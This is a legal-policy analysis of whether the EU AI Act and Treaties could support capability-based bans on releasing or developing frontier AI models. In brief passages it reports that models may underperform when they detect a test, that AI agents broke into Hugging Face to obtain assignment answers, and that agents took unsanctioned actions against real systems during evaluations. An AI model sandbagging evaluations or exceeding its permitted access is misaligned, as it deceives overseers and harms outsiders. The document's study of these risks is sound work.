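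### A drafting exercise

The following wording is an illustration, not a proposal from any institution. It replaces intimate material with biological weapons and keeps the structure of paragraph 1a:

> No provider may place on the market or put into service an AI system that gives serious help with making or using a biological weapon, where (i) that is the system's intended purpose, or (ii) such help is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it.

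The first difficulty is that "serious help" can only be judged by comparison. Anybody can recognize a fake nude by looking at it, but whether an answer about biology gives serious help depends on who is asking and what that person could have found in a library. A paragraph that is useless to a professor might save a beginner months, or be too advanced for the beginner to use. The drafters would have to name a type of user, such as someone with a basic science degree, and compare that user's progress with and without the system.

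Foreseeability is the easiest element to establish. Large developers already test their models for this danger, so they could hardly deny having thought of it. "Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective standard, so a company would gain little by avoiding the tests. The 2026 clause applies the same standard to an image company that never checked what its generator does with photographs.

"Reproducible" is harder to apply to help with a weapon than to images. An inspector can enter the same image request twenty times and count the results. Help with a weapon could be spread over weeks of conversation, with each answer harmless on its own, and the user could put the same questions to several companies' systems. An inspector could show that a system reliably answers certain questions, but would need further evidence to show that the answers add up to serious help.

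Matching the state of the art would not be enough if every company had poor filters, because under recital 12, safeguards are adequate only if they also make the output sufficiently unlikely. What counts as sufficient has to differ between the two dangers. If a filter misses one request in ten thousand, an image generator creates one more victim for every ten thousand attempts. That is serious, but the same failure rate could be intolerable if a single success might kill thousands of people. The drafters would need to tie the standard to the severity of the harm, perhaps by requiring several independent safeguards so that one trick does not defeat them all.

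The Commission has not yet settled what "adequate" means, even for images. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, notes that the guidelines from February 2025 do not cover the new prohibitions. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Anyone drafting a biology clause would benefit from reading the final guidelines first.

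Open-weight release, which lets anybody download the trained model, is the hardest case. The developer can't apply its server-side filters to downloaded copies, close suspicious accounts or recall the copies. Cleaned training data and trained refusals still offer some protection, but people with modest technical skill can often train the refusals away. The legal result then depends on whether removing them counts as "significant technical modification".

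- If it does, the provider can comply with refusals that almost any determined group could remove. The law would then tolerate the danger it was written to prevent.
- If it does not, the provider has to keep the ability itself out of the model, by removing the relevant training data or by some other method that survives retraining. A model that still has the ability cannot lawfully go out as a download, whatever else the provider does.

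The second reading turns the safeguards clause into a release threshold for open-weight models, but not for models offered through a company's own interface. This is probably the closest the 2026 wording comes to a true capability-linked ban. Recital 12 makes allowance for open-source release when it describes the duty to correct misuse, and supporters of open models would surely ask for the same allowance here. That allowance is reasonable for images, but correcting misuse after the fact may be worthless when a weapon is involved.

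The American Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act addresses part of this question by expressly including an open-source release in its definition of "deploy", which Congress.wiki reproduces. The EU rule on downloads leads to much the same result, but Article 5 refers to AI systems, so a developer that published only the model might argue that it had not released a system. To cover that case, the illustrative clause would need to mention models.

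The clause should also avoid using the Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that a specialised biological model seems to fall into a blind spot, because of ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow interpretation of them. A clause limited to that category could therefore miss tools built for biologists, even if it covered a chatbot with some knowledge of biology.

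Finally, a ban on a capability would need exceptions, because vaccine researchers need models with knowledge of dangerous organisms and testers need to try to obtain forbidden answers. The 2026 ban on child sexual abuse material already has an exception for testers. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) suggests that without such an exception, the Act leaves "a very narrow leeway" for research on prohibited systems.

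### Can anyone measure a capability well enough to punish it?

Article 5 fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, or 1.4 billion euros for a company with a turnover of 20 billion. To impose one for crossing a release threshold, an authority would have to prove that the model crossed it, and the provider would hire experts to dispute the test.

A model whose ability is close to a legal threshold could score above or below it by chance. Suppose the law banned any model that can complete at least half of a certain class of tasks, and the official test used 100 of them. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would score between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the range would narrow to roughly 47% to 53%, but good tasks in biology or hacking are expensive to write, and developers may train on them once they become public.

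A larger test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark of practical laboratory questions, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen for their own specialities. But in a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025, novices with AI help did no better overall than those who had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed a core series of laboratory tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group. The trial had 153 participants and so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and newer models are much stronger. Still, a regulator who relied on the benchmark in 2025 would have reached a very different view of "serious help" from one who relied on the trial.

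The trial measures something closer to what a biology clause would forbid, but it takes months, and few developers would want to wait that long for a result about a model that is by then out of date.

Tests can also understate a capability. Testers may not find the best way to prompt a model, users may later connect it to better tools, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects a test. A low score is therefore only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. This complicates a legal threshold, because a model could pass in March and exceed the limit in June after someone releases better software to run it with.

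The incident at Hugging Face points to an opposite error. The agents broke in to find answers for an assignment, so a score based on those answers would have overstated their ability at the assigned task and missed the hacking ability that the break-in revealed. Testing also carries risks. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK government's AI Security Institute, which recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

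Developers have dealt with the uncertainty by acting before they have proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because, although it had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, it could not rule that out. This is a sensible way for a company to treat its own product, but an authority that merely cannot rule out a capability has a poor basis for a fine unless the law requires the provider to prove safety.

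Most of the institutions needed to do the measuring are also missing, so European drafters would have few working examples to copy. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and that almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its own findings.

The British draft offers a partial solution by letting ministers prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence of a material improvement in a dangerous skill, "but not conclusive evidence". The standard is what a person with relevant expertise would conclude from everything reasonably available. A court could then weigh a benchmark against a laboratory trial, and a provider could explain why its score was misleading. The drawback is that providers would have less certainty before release. A legislature could reduce this drawback by separating the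 ban from the punishment, so that a high score leads first to an order to keep the model off the market, and a fine follows only if the provider ignores the order or hid what it knew.

### The comparison with "significant harm"

Supporters of a capability trigger can reasonably answer complaints about vagueness by pointing out that Article 5 is already vague. Point (a) depends on "significant harm", which has no numerical definition. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission looks for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, which is hardly more exact. Point (a) also covers harm that is only reasonably likely, so an authority may have to make a forecast, as it would under a capability trigger. If the EU can attach its highest fines to that standard, the argument goes, it can attach them to "serious help" with a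 biological weapon.

This shows that a trigger does not have to be numerical. The existing standard is still untested, since no authority had announced any action under Article 5 by early 2026, and courts have had no chance to find out how hard "significant" is to apply. A ban on a capability would also require a different kind of evidence. Courts have long experience of deciding whether somebody lost money or suffered psychological damage, and in most cases there will be victims to ask, but nobody has comparable experience of deciding how much a model would have helped a hypothetical novice.

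The most important difference is whether a careful provider can respond to the uncertainty. A company unsure whether its chatbot might cause significant harm can add warnings, limit certain conversations and watch for complaints, and each step makes a breach less likely. Providers can respond to the safeguards clause in the same way, so its open wording is tolerable even though a breach can bring a very large fine. Under a release threshold, such steps would not affect whether a model was banned. A provider whose model was near the threshold could only weaken it, or hold it back and hope that the authority's testers agreed with its own.

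## Which legal limits a ban on frontier models would meet

A ban on frontier models could meet legal obstacles in the Commission's review method, the AI Act and the EU Treaties. The Commission can change its method on its own. The Parliament and the Council can amend the Act by passing a new law. Changing the Treaties normally requires every member state to agree to the change and then ratify it.

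### Would a frontier capability pass the Commission's review?

For example, a model might be able to give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon. Under its present method, the Commission would see a case for a ban only if this ability undermined EU values or Charter rights, and if other EU law did not fully address it.

The Charter protects life in Article 2 and physical integrity in Article 3, and an engineered epidemic would harm both. But the company selling the model has not harmed anyone. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people living nearby, because the authorities had known of the danger and had not acted. The Charter gives the right to life the same meaning, so a danger can raise a rights issue before anyone dies. However, the duty in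 that case fell on a government. The case gives the EU a reason to regulate a dangerous model, but does not establish that a company violates anyone's rights by selling one.

The word "practice" may be a greater obstacle. In its first review report, the European Commission described the existing bans as covering practices that "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights", and it looked for new practices that are "especially harmful and abusive". A model's ability is not a practice, but selling the model without safeguards while knowing what it can do fits the description better, and the 2026 prohibitions already treat the careless release of an image generator as a practice. A release threshold fits badly because it would apply however careful the provider was.

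A ban would be harder to justify if other EU law already dealt with the danger. A 2017 directive on terrorism makes it a crime to develop biological weapons for terrorist purposes, or to train someone knowing that they intend to use the skills for terrorism. A company that sells a general chatbot has no such knowledge, so the directive punishes the attacker but doesn't stop the company from selling the chatbot. EU controls on goods with both civilian and military uses mainly concern exports. The AI Act's own chapter on general-purpose models is a more serious obstacle to a ban, because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission turned down many suggestions in 2025 because other parts of the Act dealt with them. Supporters of a ban would therefore have to show that the chapter on models leaves part of the danger uncovered.

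The hardest part of the method to pass is the evidence filter, which admits only harm that a reported incident caused or was likely to cause. A high score on a virology test is not an incident, but an arrest might be if the suspect had used a chatbot to get most of the way to building a weapon. A review of events in 2026 could count harm from hacking, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed an outsider.

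The Commission could treat catalogues of AI risks and test results as evidence in its next review without anyone's permission. It has already consulted the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue that classifies how, when and why AI risks arise, but used it mainly to design the analysis of incidents. If the Commission did not use such evidence, the Parliament and the Council could still add a ban to a bill under negotiation, as they did in 2026.

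### Rewriting the Act

Article 5 concerns AI systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* confirms that a model alone is not one. An amending law could cover models by adding "or general-purpose AI model" to the new prohibition. The Act already applies to companies that place such models on the market, so a ban on release would not require widening the Act's scope. The exclusions in Article 2, which Osborne Clarke gives in their current wording, are a bigger problem.

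One limit is that the Act does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" narrows this exclusion considerably. Under recital 24, in the text that Smuha introduces, the Act does cover a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, as well as a military system that the police later borrow. A developer therefore could not escape a ban by also selling its public chatbot to a defence ministry. But a model that the ministry ordered purely for its own operations would stay outside the Act, however dangerous it was.

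This exclusion partly reflects a Treaty limit, which the legislature could not remove by deleting the wording. Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (2020) that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a national measure from EU law. Even so, an amendment to Article 5 could not transfer decisions about a country's own defence to the EU. The explicit military exclusion mentions only AI systems, so a ban on models should extend it to models to avoid a dispute.

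The Act also excludes systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads this narrowly, as requiring that science be the only purpose of both building and using the model. Recital 25 supports that reading because it keeps other AI systems within the Act even when researchers use them. A frontier model that its developer also sells for customer service would not qualify.

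A model built only to help invent better AI is a harder case. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from research aimed at products. It defines scientific research as controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it would count as scientific research, but a system that makes a company's next product cheaper to train would not.

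The analogy works better for purpose than for size, since the Large Hadron Collider, as Pistillo acknowledges, is pure science on an enormous scale. EU data protection law also treats applied and privately funded work as scientific research. A court that adopted this broader view could exempt much more of a commercial laboratory's work.

The exclusion that matters most for a ban on development is Article 2(8), which covers "any research, testing or development activity" before release, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo divides the usual development process into three stages (planning and experiments, the main training run, and later training that refines the model) and leaves open whether the exclusion covers all of them. The word "any" suggests that it does. A ban on development would contradict Article 2(8), so the amending law would have to make an exception to it.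 The law would also have to add development to the acts that Article 5 forbids and change the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which leaves out models still in research or prototyping.

These changes would take only a few lines, but they would alter the character of the Act, because a company could then break a product safety law before it had a product.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

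Developers often use a model themselves before selling it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, which found that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. A company might also keep its best model in-house permanently and use it to build others. This internal use comes after the research that Article 2(8) protects, but before any sale.

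The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". If a company in Paris gives its engineers a coding agent that it has built, this seems to fit, and a use that the company intends for itself can be an intended purpose. Article 2 does not mention putting a *model* into service, however. Recital 97 fills most of that gap in the following way:

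1. A developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service.
2. The model then counts as placed on the market, so the obligations for models apply to it.
3. Those obligations do not apply if the developer uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
4. Models with systemic risk, however, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

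The recital does not expressly make the rule on systemic risk override the exception for internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) allows the exception only for models without systemic risk. On that reading, frontier models would generally not qualify. Even the ordinary exception might not cover a coding agent that writes most of a company's next product, because the agent is arguably essential to that product. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise counts internal use as placing on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others.

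This gives the Commission a reasonable basis for supervising frontier models inside laboratories, but a weaker one for applying Article 5 to them. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The obligations that recital 97 refers to are those in the chapter on models. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use at all.

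The company's location matters too. Suppose a Californian developer has an office in Paris:

- If staff in Paris use the internal system, the company is probably putting it into service for its own use in the Union.
- If only staff in California use it, but the Paris office works with the results, the Act may apply because somebody uses the system's output in the Union.
- If neither the system nor its output reaches the Union, the Act does not apply.

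An amending law could remove the doubt in the first two cases by expressly mentioning internal use, as California's Senate Bill 53 does when it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models. A ban on release could therefore also cover internal use in Europe without prohibiting training.

### When the EU may ban a product outright

The EU can legislate only where the Treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to align national laws so that the internal market works properly. Its rules on certain police uses of AI also rest on Article 16, which concerns personal data. The EU based the Omnibus, including the two new prohibitions, on Article 114 alone. The Court of Justice has explained, mostly in tobacco cases, how a power meant to open markets can justify banning a product.

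In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and Germany sued. The Court of Justice annulled the directive in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually known as *Tobacco Advertising*. It held that what is now Article 114 gives no general power to regulate the internal market. A law based on that article must genuinely improve the conditions for trade, for example by removing obstacles that exist or are likely to arise. A ban on advertising in magazines might have met this test because magazines cross borders, but banning advertising on ashtrays and parasols in cafés did nothing for trade between countries.

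The Court reached a different result on snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip. The EU banned its sale everywhere except Sweden, and the Court upheld the ban in *Swedish Match AB and Swedish Match UK Ltd v Secretary of State* (2004). Some member states had already moved to ban snus while others allowed it, so national laws were dividing the market. The Court accepted that the EU may respond to such differences by banning a product altogether. A common ban replaces conflicting national rules with one, even though it does not help anyone sell the product.

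In *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), the Court upheld a later directive that banned cigarettes with flavours such as menthol. The EU did not have to wait until every country had its own rules, which makes the judgment relevant to new technologies. National laws would probably have diverged, because international guidelines discouraged flavours that make smoking attractive but left governments to choose their own measures.

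Safety can be the main reason for a law passed under the EU's internal market power. In *The Queen v. Secretary of State* (2002), a case brought by British American Tobacco, the Court held that the EU may use this power even where public health is a decisive factor, provided that the law also improves the market.

Firearms may be the closest comparison. An EU directive bars civilians, with exceptions, from owning semi-automatic rifles fitted with magazines for more than ten rounds. The Czech Republic argued that this was really a measure against crime, but the Court upheld it in 2019. The Court considered the amendment together with the internal market law it changed, and accepted that the EU could update that law as dangers changed. The ban depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its owner wants it for. EU law therefore already contains something close to a ban based on capability, and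 it rests on the same Treaty article as the AI Act.

A ban on releasing frontier models could probably rest on Article 114 as well. The weak point is showing that national rules differ or are likely to. Governments have not so far banned models for their capabilities, so the EU would have to explain why they were likely to start. Italy's restriction of ChatGPT in spring 2023 is some evidence that governments act alone when they are worried. After the Italian data protection authority acted, OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks, while people in other member states went on using it. A serious incident with a frontier model could easily lead to several national bans.

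Under the firearms judgment, once the EU legislature has harmonised a field, it can update the common rules without waiting for the market to fragment. This helps the EU because opponents could argue that the AI Act already prevents national bans, since recital 1 describes it as stopping member states from restricting AI unless the Act authorises them to.

*Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited* reports frequent criticism that the Court's case law gives the EU almost unlimited power over matters that belong to the member states. *Internal Market as an Excuse* (Delhomme, 2017) makes a related criticism of the EU's campaign against tobacco, which relies on market powers where the EU's powers over health are limited. This criticism is persuasive, because it is hard to believe that lawmakers banned menthol cigarettes mainly to help trade. But the Court has kept to its approach for more than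 twenty years, and that approach would favour a ban on frontier models.

### Why a ban on training is harder to ground

National rules on the sale of models can obstruct trade, because a model offered for sale can cross borders. Stopping the training of a model that would stay in a data centre, without crossing a border, does not obviously help anyone to trade, so a training ban may face the same objection as the ban on advertising on ashtrays.

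Supporters' best precedent is again British American Tobacco. The directive in that case limited the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarettes, even those made in the EU for export. The manufacturer objected that exports have nothing to do with the EU's internal market. The Court accepted the limits on manufacture for export because those cigarettes could be brought back illegally, which would undermine the limits on cigarettes sold in the EU.

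The same argument could apply to models. Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can run it, and copying them is much easier than smuggling cigarettes. If the EU banned the release of a certain kind of model, it could argue that training one in Europe creates a risk of theft or leaks that would defeat the ban. The argument is strong against a developer that plans to publish its model outside the EU, since Europeans could download it minutes later. It is much weaker against a developer that keeps its model under tight security, because a court might well ask why a rule on security would not be enough.

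A 2010 directive on animal experiments is another precedent. It also rests on Article 114, and it restricts what scientists may do in laboratories and allows research on great apes only in exceptional cases. The EU reasoned that different national rules distorted competition between laboratories and hindered trade in products that depend on such research. By the same reasoning, if France banned large training runs and Germany did not, developers would move to Germany, and the EU could adopt a common rule. Recital 1 of the AI Act also lists "development" among the activities for which the Act provides a uniform framework.

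The comparison with the directive on animal experiments has limits, because that directive mostly sets conditions under which research may continue, while a ban on training would end a whole line of work. The EU would also have to show that member states were likely to adopt different rules on training, and it has little evidence of that. National bans would strengthen the case for an EU ban. The AI Act may leave governments room to pass national bans, since it does not apply to research before release, but developers would cite recital 1 to argue that it leaves no such room.

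### Proportionality and fundamental rights

Even a law with the right legal basis must be proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for its aim and goes no further than necessary. The Court gives the legislature wide discretion where a decision involves political choices and complex technical assessments, and normally intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

The tobacco cases show that the Court of Justice gives the EU room to adopt broad product bans. In *Philip Morris*, it held that the EU could apply the same rules to all characterising flavours, despite the argument that menthol does not attract young people. A ban on models above a threshold might benefit from the same reasoning, even if it caught some that turned out to be harmless. In 2018 the Court upheld the snus ban again, although the manufacturer pointed to newer evidence that snus is less harmful than cigarettes,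 which remain legal. According to Delhomme's *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court*, the ruling found no breach of proportionality or non-discrimination. A developer could therefore not defeat a ban simply by pointing to a more dangerous product that is still on sale.

The EU may also act before the evidence is complete. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a court upheld an EU ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed, a practice the EU feared would help bacteria in humans become resistant. The court held that the authorities did not have to wait for proof of harm, but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Under this test, the EU would need a scientific assessment of what a model can do, but not a recorded incident. The Treaties therefore require less evidence than the Commission's own review method.

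A ban must go no further than necessary, so the EU could more easily defend one that covers only models lacking safeguards. A complete ban is hard to call necessary if a company can make its model safe to sell. To defend a release threshold, the EU would have to show that no safeguard is reliable enough for the danger in question. This would be easier to show for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards.

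Subsidiarity, the requirement that the EU act only where member states cannot do enough alone, is a smaller obstacle to a ban on release. The Court of Justice applied it to internal market laws in British American Tobacco, and national differences that justify using Article 114 usually help to satisfy it. Separate national bans would work badly because people could often reach a banned model through a provider in a neighbouring country. A government could control a data centre on its own territory much more easily, though a dangerous model would also cause harm elsewhere.

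Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, but the EU may limit that freedom by a proportionate law that respects its essence. A narrow ban should respect that essence, because a developer barred from selling its most dangerous model could still sell its others. A company with only one product would suffer more, but the Charter does not guarantee anyone a market for a particular product. Developers who publish their models openly might also invoke freedom of expression.

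Article 13 of the Charter, which protects scientific research, is a greater problem for a ban on developing models than for a ban on releasing them. A ban on release would leave scientists free to build models, although academics who rely on downloading them would lose some of their tools. A ban on training would forbid the research itself, but would not necessarily be unlawful. The Charter already rules out one thing scientists might want to do, because Article 3 prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. But cloning is a single, well-defined act. A ban on training every model above a certain size would need exceptions for safety research and medicine, and good evidence that size is a fair guide to danger.

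### Article 352 as a fallback

If Article 114 did not support a ban on development, the EU could turn to Article 352 TFEU, which allows it to act where a measure is necessary to achieve one of the Treaties' objectives but no other article provides the power. The Commission must propose the measure, the Parliament must consent, and the Council must be unanimous, so any single member state could block it.

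Some governments also need domestic approval. In Germany, for example, the government may vote for a measure under Article 352 only after the national legislature has passed a statute approving it. The article cannot extend the EU's powers beyond the general framework of the Treaties, so the EU could not use it to regulate national defence.

A suitable objective would be fairly easy to find, since Article 3 TEU refers to the well-being of the Union's peoples. Opponents would certainly point out that the same article also commits the EU to promoting scientific and technological advance. Because Articles 114 and 352 TFEU prescribe different procedures, the ban would probably have to be a separate law rather than an addition to Article 5 of the AI Act.

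The EU could also use criminal law, since Article 83 TFEU allows it to set minimum rules on serious crimes in listed fields, including terrorism and computer crime. Such rules would suit the deliberate development of an AI weapon better than the training of a general-purpose model, and they too would be separate from the AI Act.

### Models trained outside the Union

Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers who place systems or models on the Union market, wherever they are established. The EU could therefore bar a model trained in California from sale in all 27 member states and fine its developer a share of worldwide turnover.

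A developer might try to avoid the ban by running the model abroad and sending only the results to European customers. But Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the Union where the system's output "is used in the Union". Recital 22 explains the rule as a way to prevent circumvention, but refers to output "intended to be used" there. This narrower wording would exclude a foreign company whose client passed its results on to Europe without the company's knowledge.

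None of this allows the EU to stop the training. Its inspectors cannot legally enter a Californian data centre, and enforcing an order to shut one down would depend on American cooperation. European competition law applies to some foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union, and a lawyer could argue that a model that endangers Europeans should be treated similarly. Even if a court agreed, the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business or property in Europe.

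The EU can put pressure on foreign developers by making access to its market depend on how they behave elsewhere. EU cosmetics law similarly restricts the sale of products with ingredients tested on animals. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that this restriction can cover tests outside the EU if a company relies on the results to prove that its product is safe for the European market. The EU could likewise exclude a harmless model if its developer used a banned one to make it. This would raise questions under international trade law, and a company could still decide that the banned model was worth more than its European sales.

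Territorial limits also affect whether a ban on training is suitable for its aim. Schwab and colleagues count the EU among the jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, so a ban that applied only in Europe might stop very little today, and a court could reasonably ask what it achieved. The EU's best answer would be that the ban prevents laboratories from moving to Europe, or European companies from catching up by dangerous means.

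### What blocks each ban

| Obstacle | Ban on release | Ban on development |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's review method | Discourages a proposal if no harm has occurred, but does not bind the legislature | The same |
| The Act's wording | Requires a small amendment to cover models, and a clear rule on internal use | Requires an exception to Article 2(8), a new definition of models and a new forbidden act |
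| The Treaties | Probably allow it under Article 114, more safely if it depends on missing safeguards | Probably do not allow a general ban under Article 114; Article 352 requires unanimity |

A ban on releasing or developing frontier models would still not cover purely military ones. For other models, the Parliament and the Council could use ordinary legislation to remove every clear obstacle to a ban on release. They could not do this for a general ban on development, because the EU lacks the necessary power under the Treaties and amending the Act would not create it.

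A narrower rule on development might still be possible. The EU could ban the release of a clearly defined kind of model, then forbid anyone to train such a model in the Union for publication or sale abroad. Like the limits on cigarettes made for export, the rule on training would be meant to protect the rule on sale. It would not apply to a developer that kept the model for its own use, the case that most worries supporters of a ban on superintelligence.

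## What the Act's rules on general-purpose models already allow

A ban on dangerous models may not need to be in Article 5. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models already classifies them partly by capability, and the Commission can tell a provider to take a model off the Union market. People who think this is enough would keep Article 5 as a list of harmful practices and use the model rules for restrictions that depend on what a model can do.

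### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models apply only to those with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two routes into this class. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should establish with suitable tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

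The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this test is relative, an older model could in principle stop meeting it as the best models improve, without becoming less dangerous.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will do so, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Developers plan in advance how much computing power they will use, so this duty can begin before the model exists.

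The presumption is based on the amount of computation, but the provider can contest it. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*). These include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the computation used for training, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, so popularity can count towards designation as well as ability.

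The Commission can move the 10^25 threshold, add benchmarks and indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. Under Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. The Commission could, for instance, add a score on a test of hacking ability, but the provider of a model that reached it would only take on extra duties. Only the Parliament and the Council can amend the articles that set out those duties, the Commission's enforcement powers and the fines, so a delegated act under Article 51 could not turn the classification into a ban.

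### What Article 55 requires

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties beyond those that apply to other general-purpose models. The wording is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
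- They must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The second duty matters most here. It requires a provider to mitigate the risk, but Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain when the model goes on sale. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is therefore lawful if its provider has done enough to reduce that risk.

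Until a European technical standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that do not follow one must show the Commission that they meet the same duties in another adequate way.

### Thresholds that the companies write

Independent experts drafted the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk.

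The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks specific to their model. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed the same four risks along with threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

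For each risk, a signatory goes through roughly these steps:

1. It defines measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached.
2. It decides in advance what would make the risk at each tier acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are less reliable than they seem.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with these criteria.
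4. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Where necessary, it must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it.

A company might set a tier for models that give substantial biological help to someone with a basic science degree. The company can still sell a model that reaches this tier if filters and customer checks reduce the risk enough. If they do not, it has promised not to release the model or develop it further. The promise therefore extends to development work in the laboratory, which Article 5 does not cover.

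This is the closest the EU's current rules come to a ban linked to a model's capabilities, but the companies write most of it themselves. Each signatory chooses its tiers and acceptance criteria, runs many of the tests and makes the first judgement about the results. Two companies could therefore find the same ability in their models, and one could reasonably release while the other held back. The Code calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. The AI Office can challenge the report, but signatories don't need its approval before releasing the model.

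The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with Article 55, but it is not bound by the signatories' promise to stop when risk is unacceptable.

The Act originally allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union. The Omnibus replaced the paragraph containing that power, and the new version requires the Commission only to assess the code, monitor it and publish its view of whether it is adequate. Under another paragraph of Article 56, the Commission could still adopt common rules if it found the Code inadequate. That would be awkward now, because the Commission endorsed the Code in 2025.

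### From a question to a recall

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Those powers fall into a rough order of severity.

The Commission's mildest measure is to request documents and information. A request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

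Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it already has is insufficient. It must consult the AI Board first. The Commission may appoint independent experts and can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. This matters for a rule tied to a model's capabilities because a public authority can test the model without relying on the developer's own results.

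The third rung is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider do any of the following:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the Union
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level
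- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The Commission can require better safeguards only after it has evaluated the model and found serious cause for concern. The Act states no such condition for withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, the Act would let the Commission demand a model's removal more easily than an extra filter. No court has ruled on the point, but a court would probably reject that reading, because a measure must be proportionate and a developer would argue that the Commission should have tried safeguards first.

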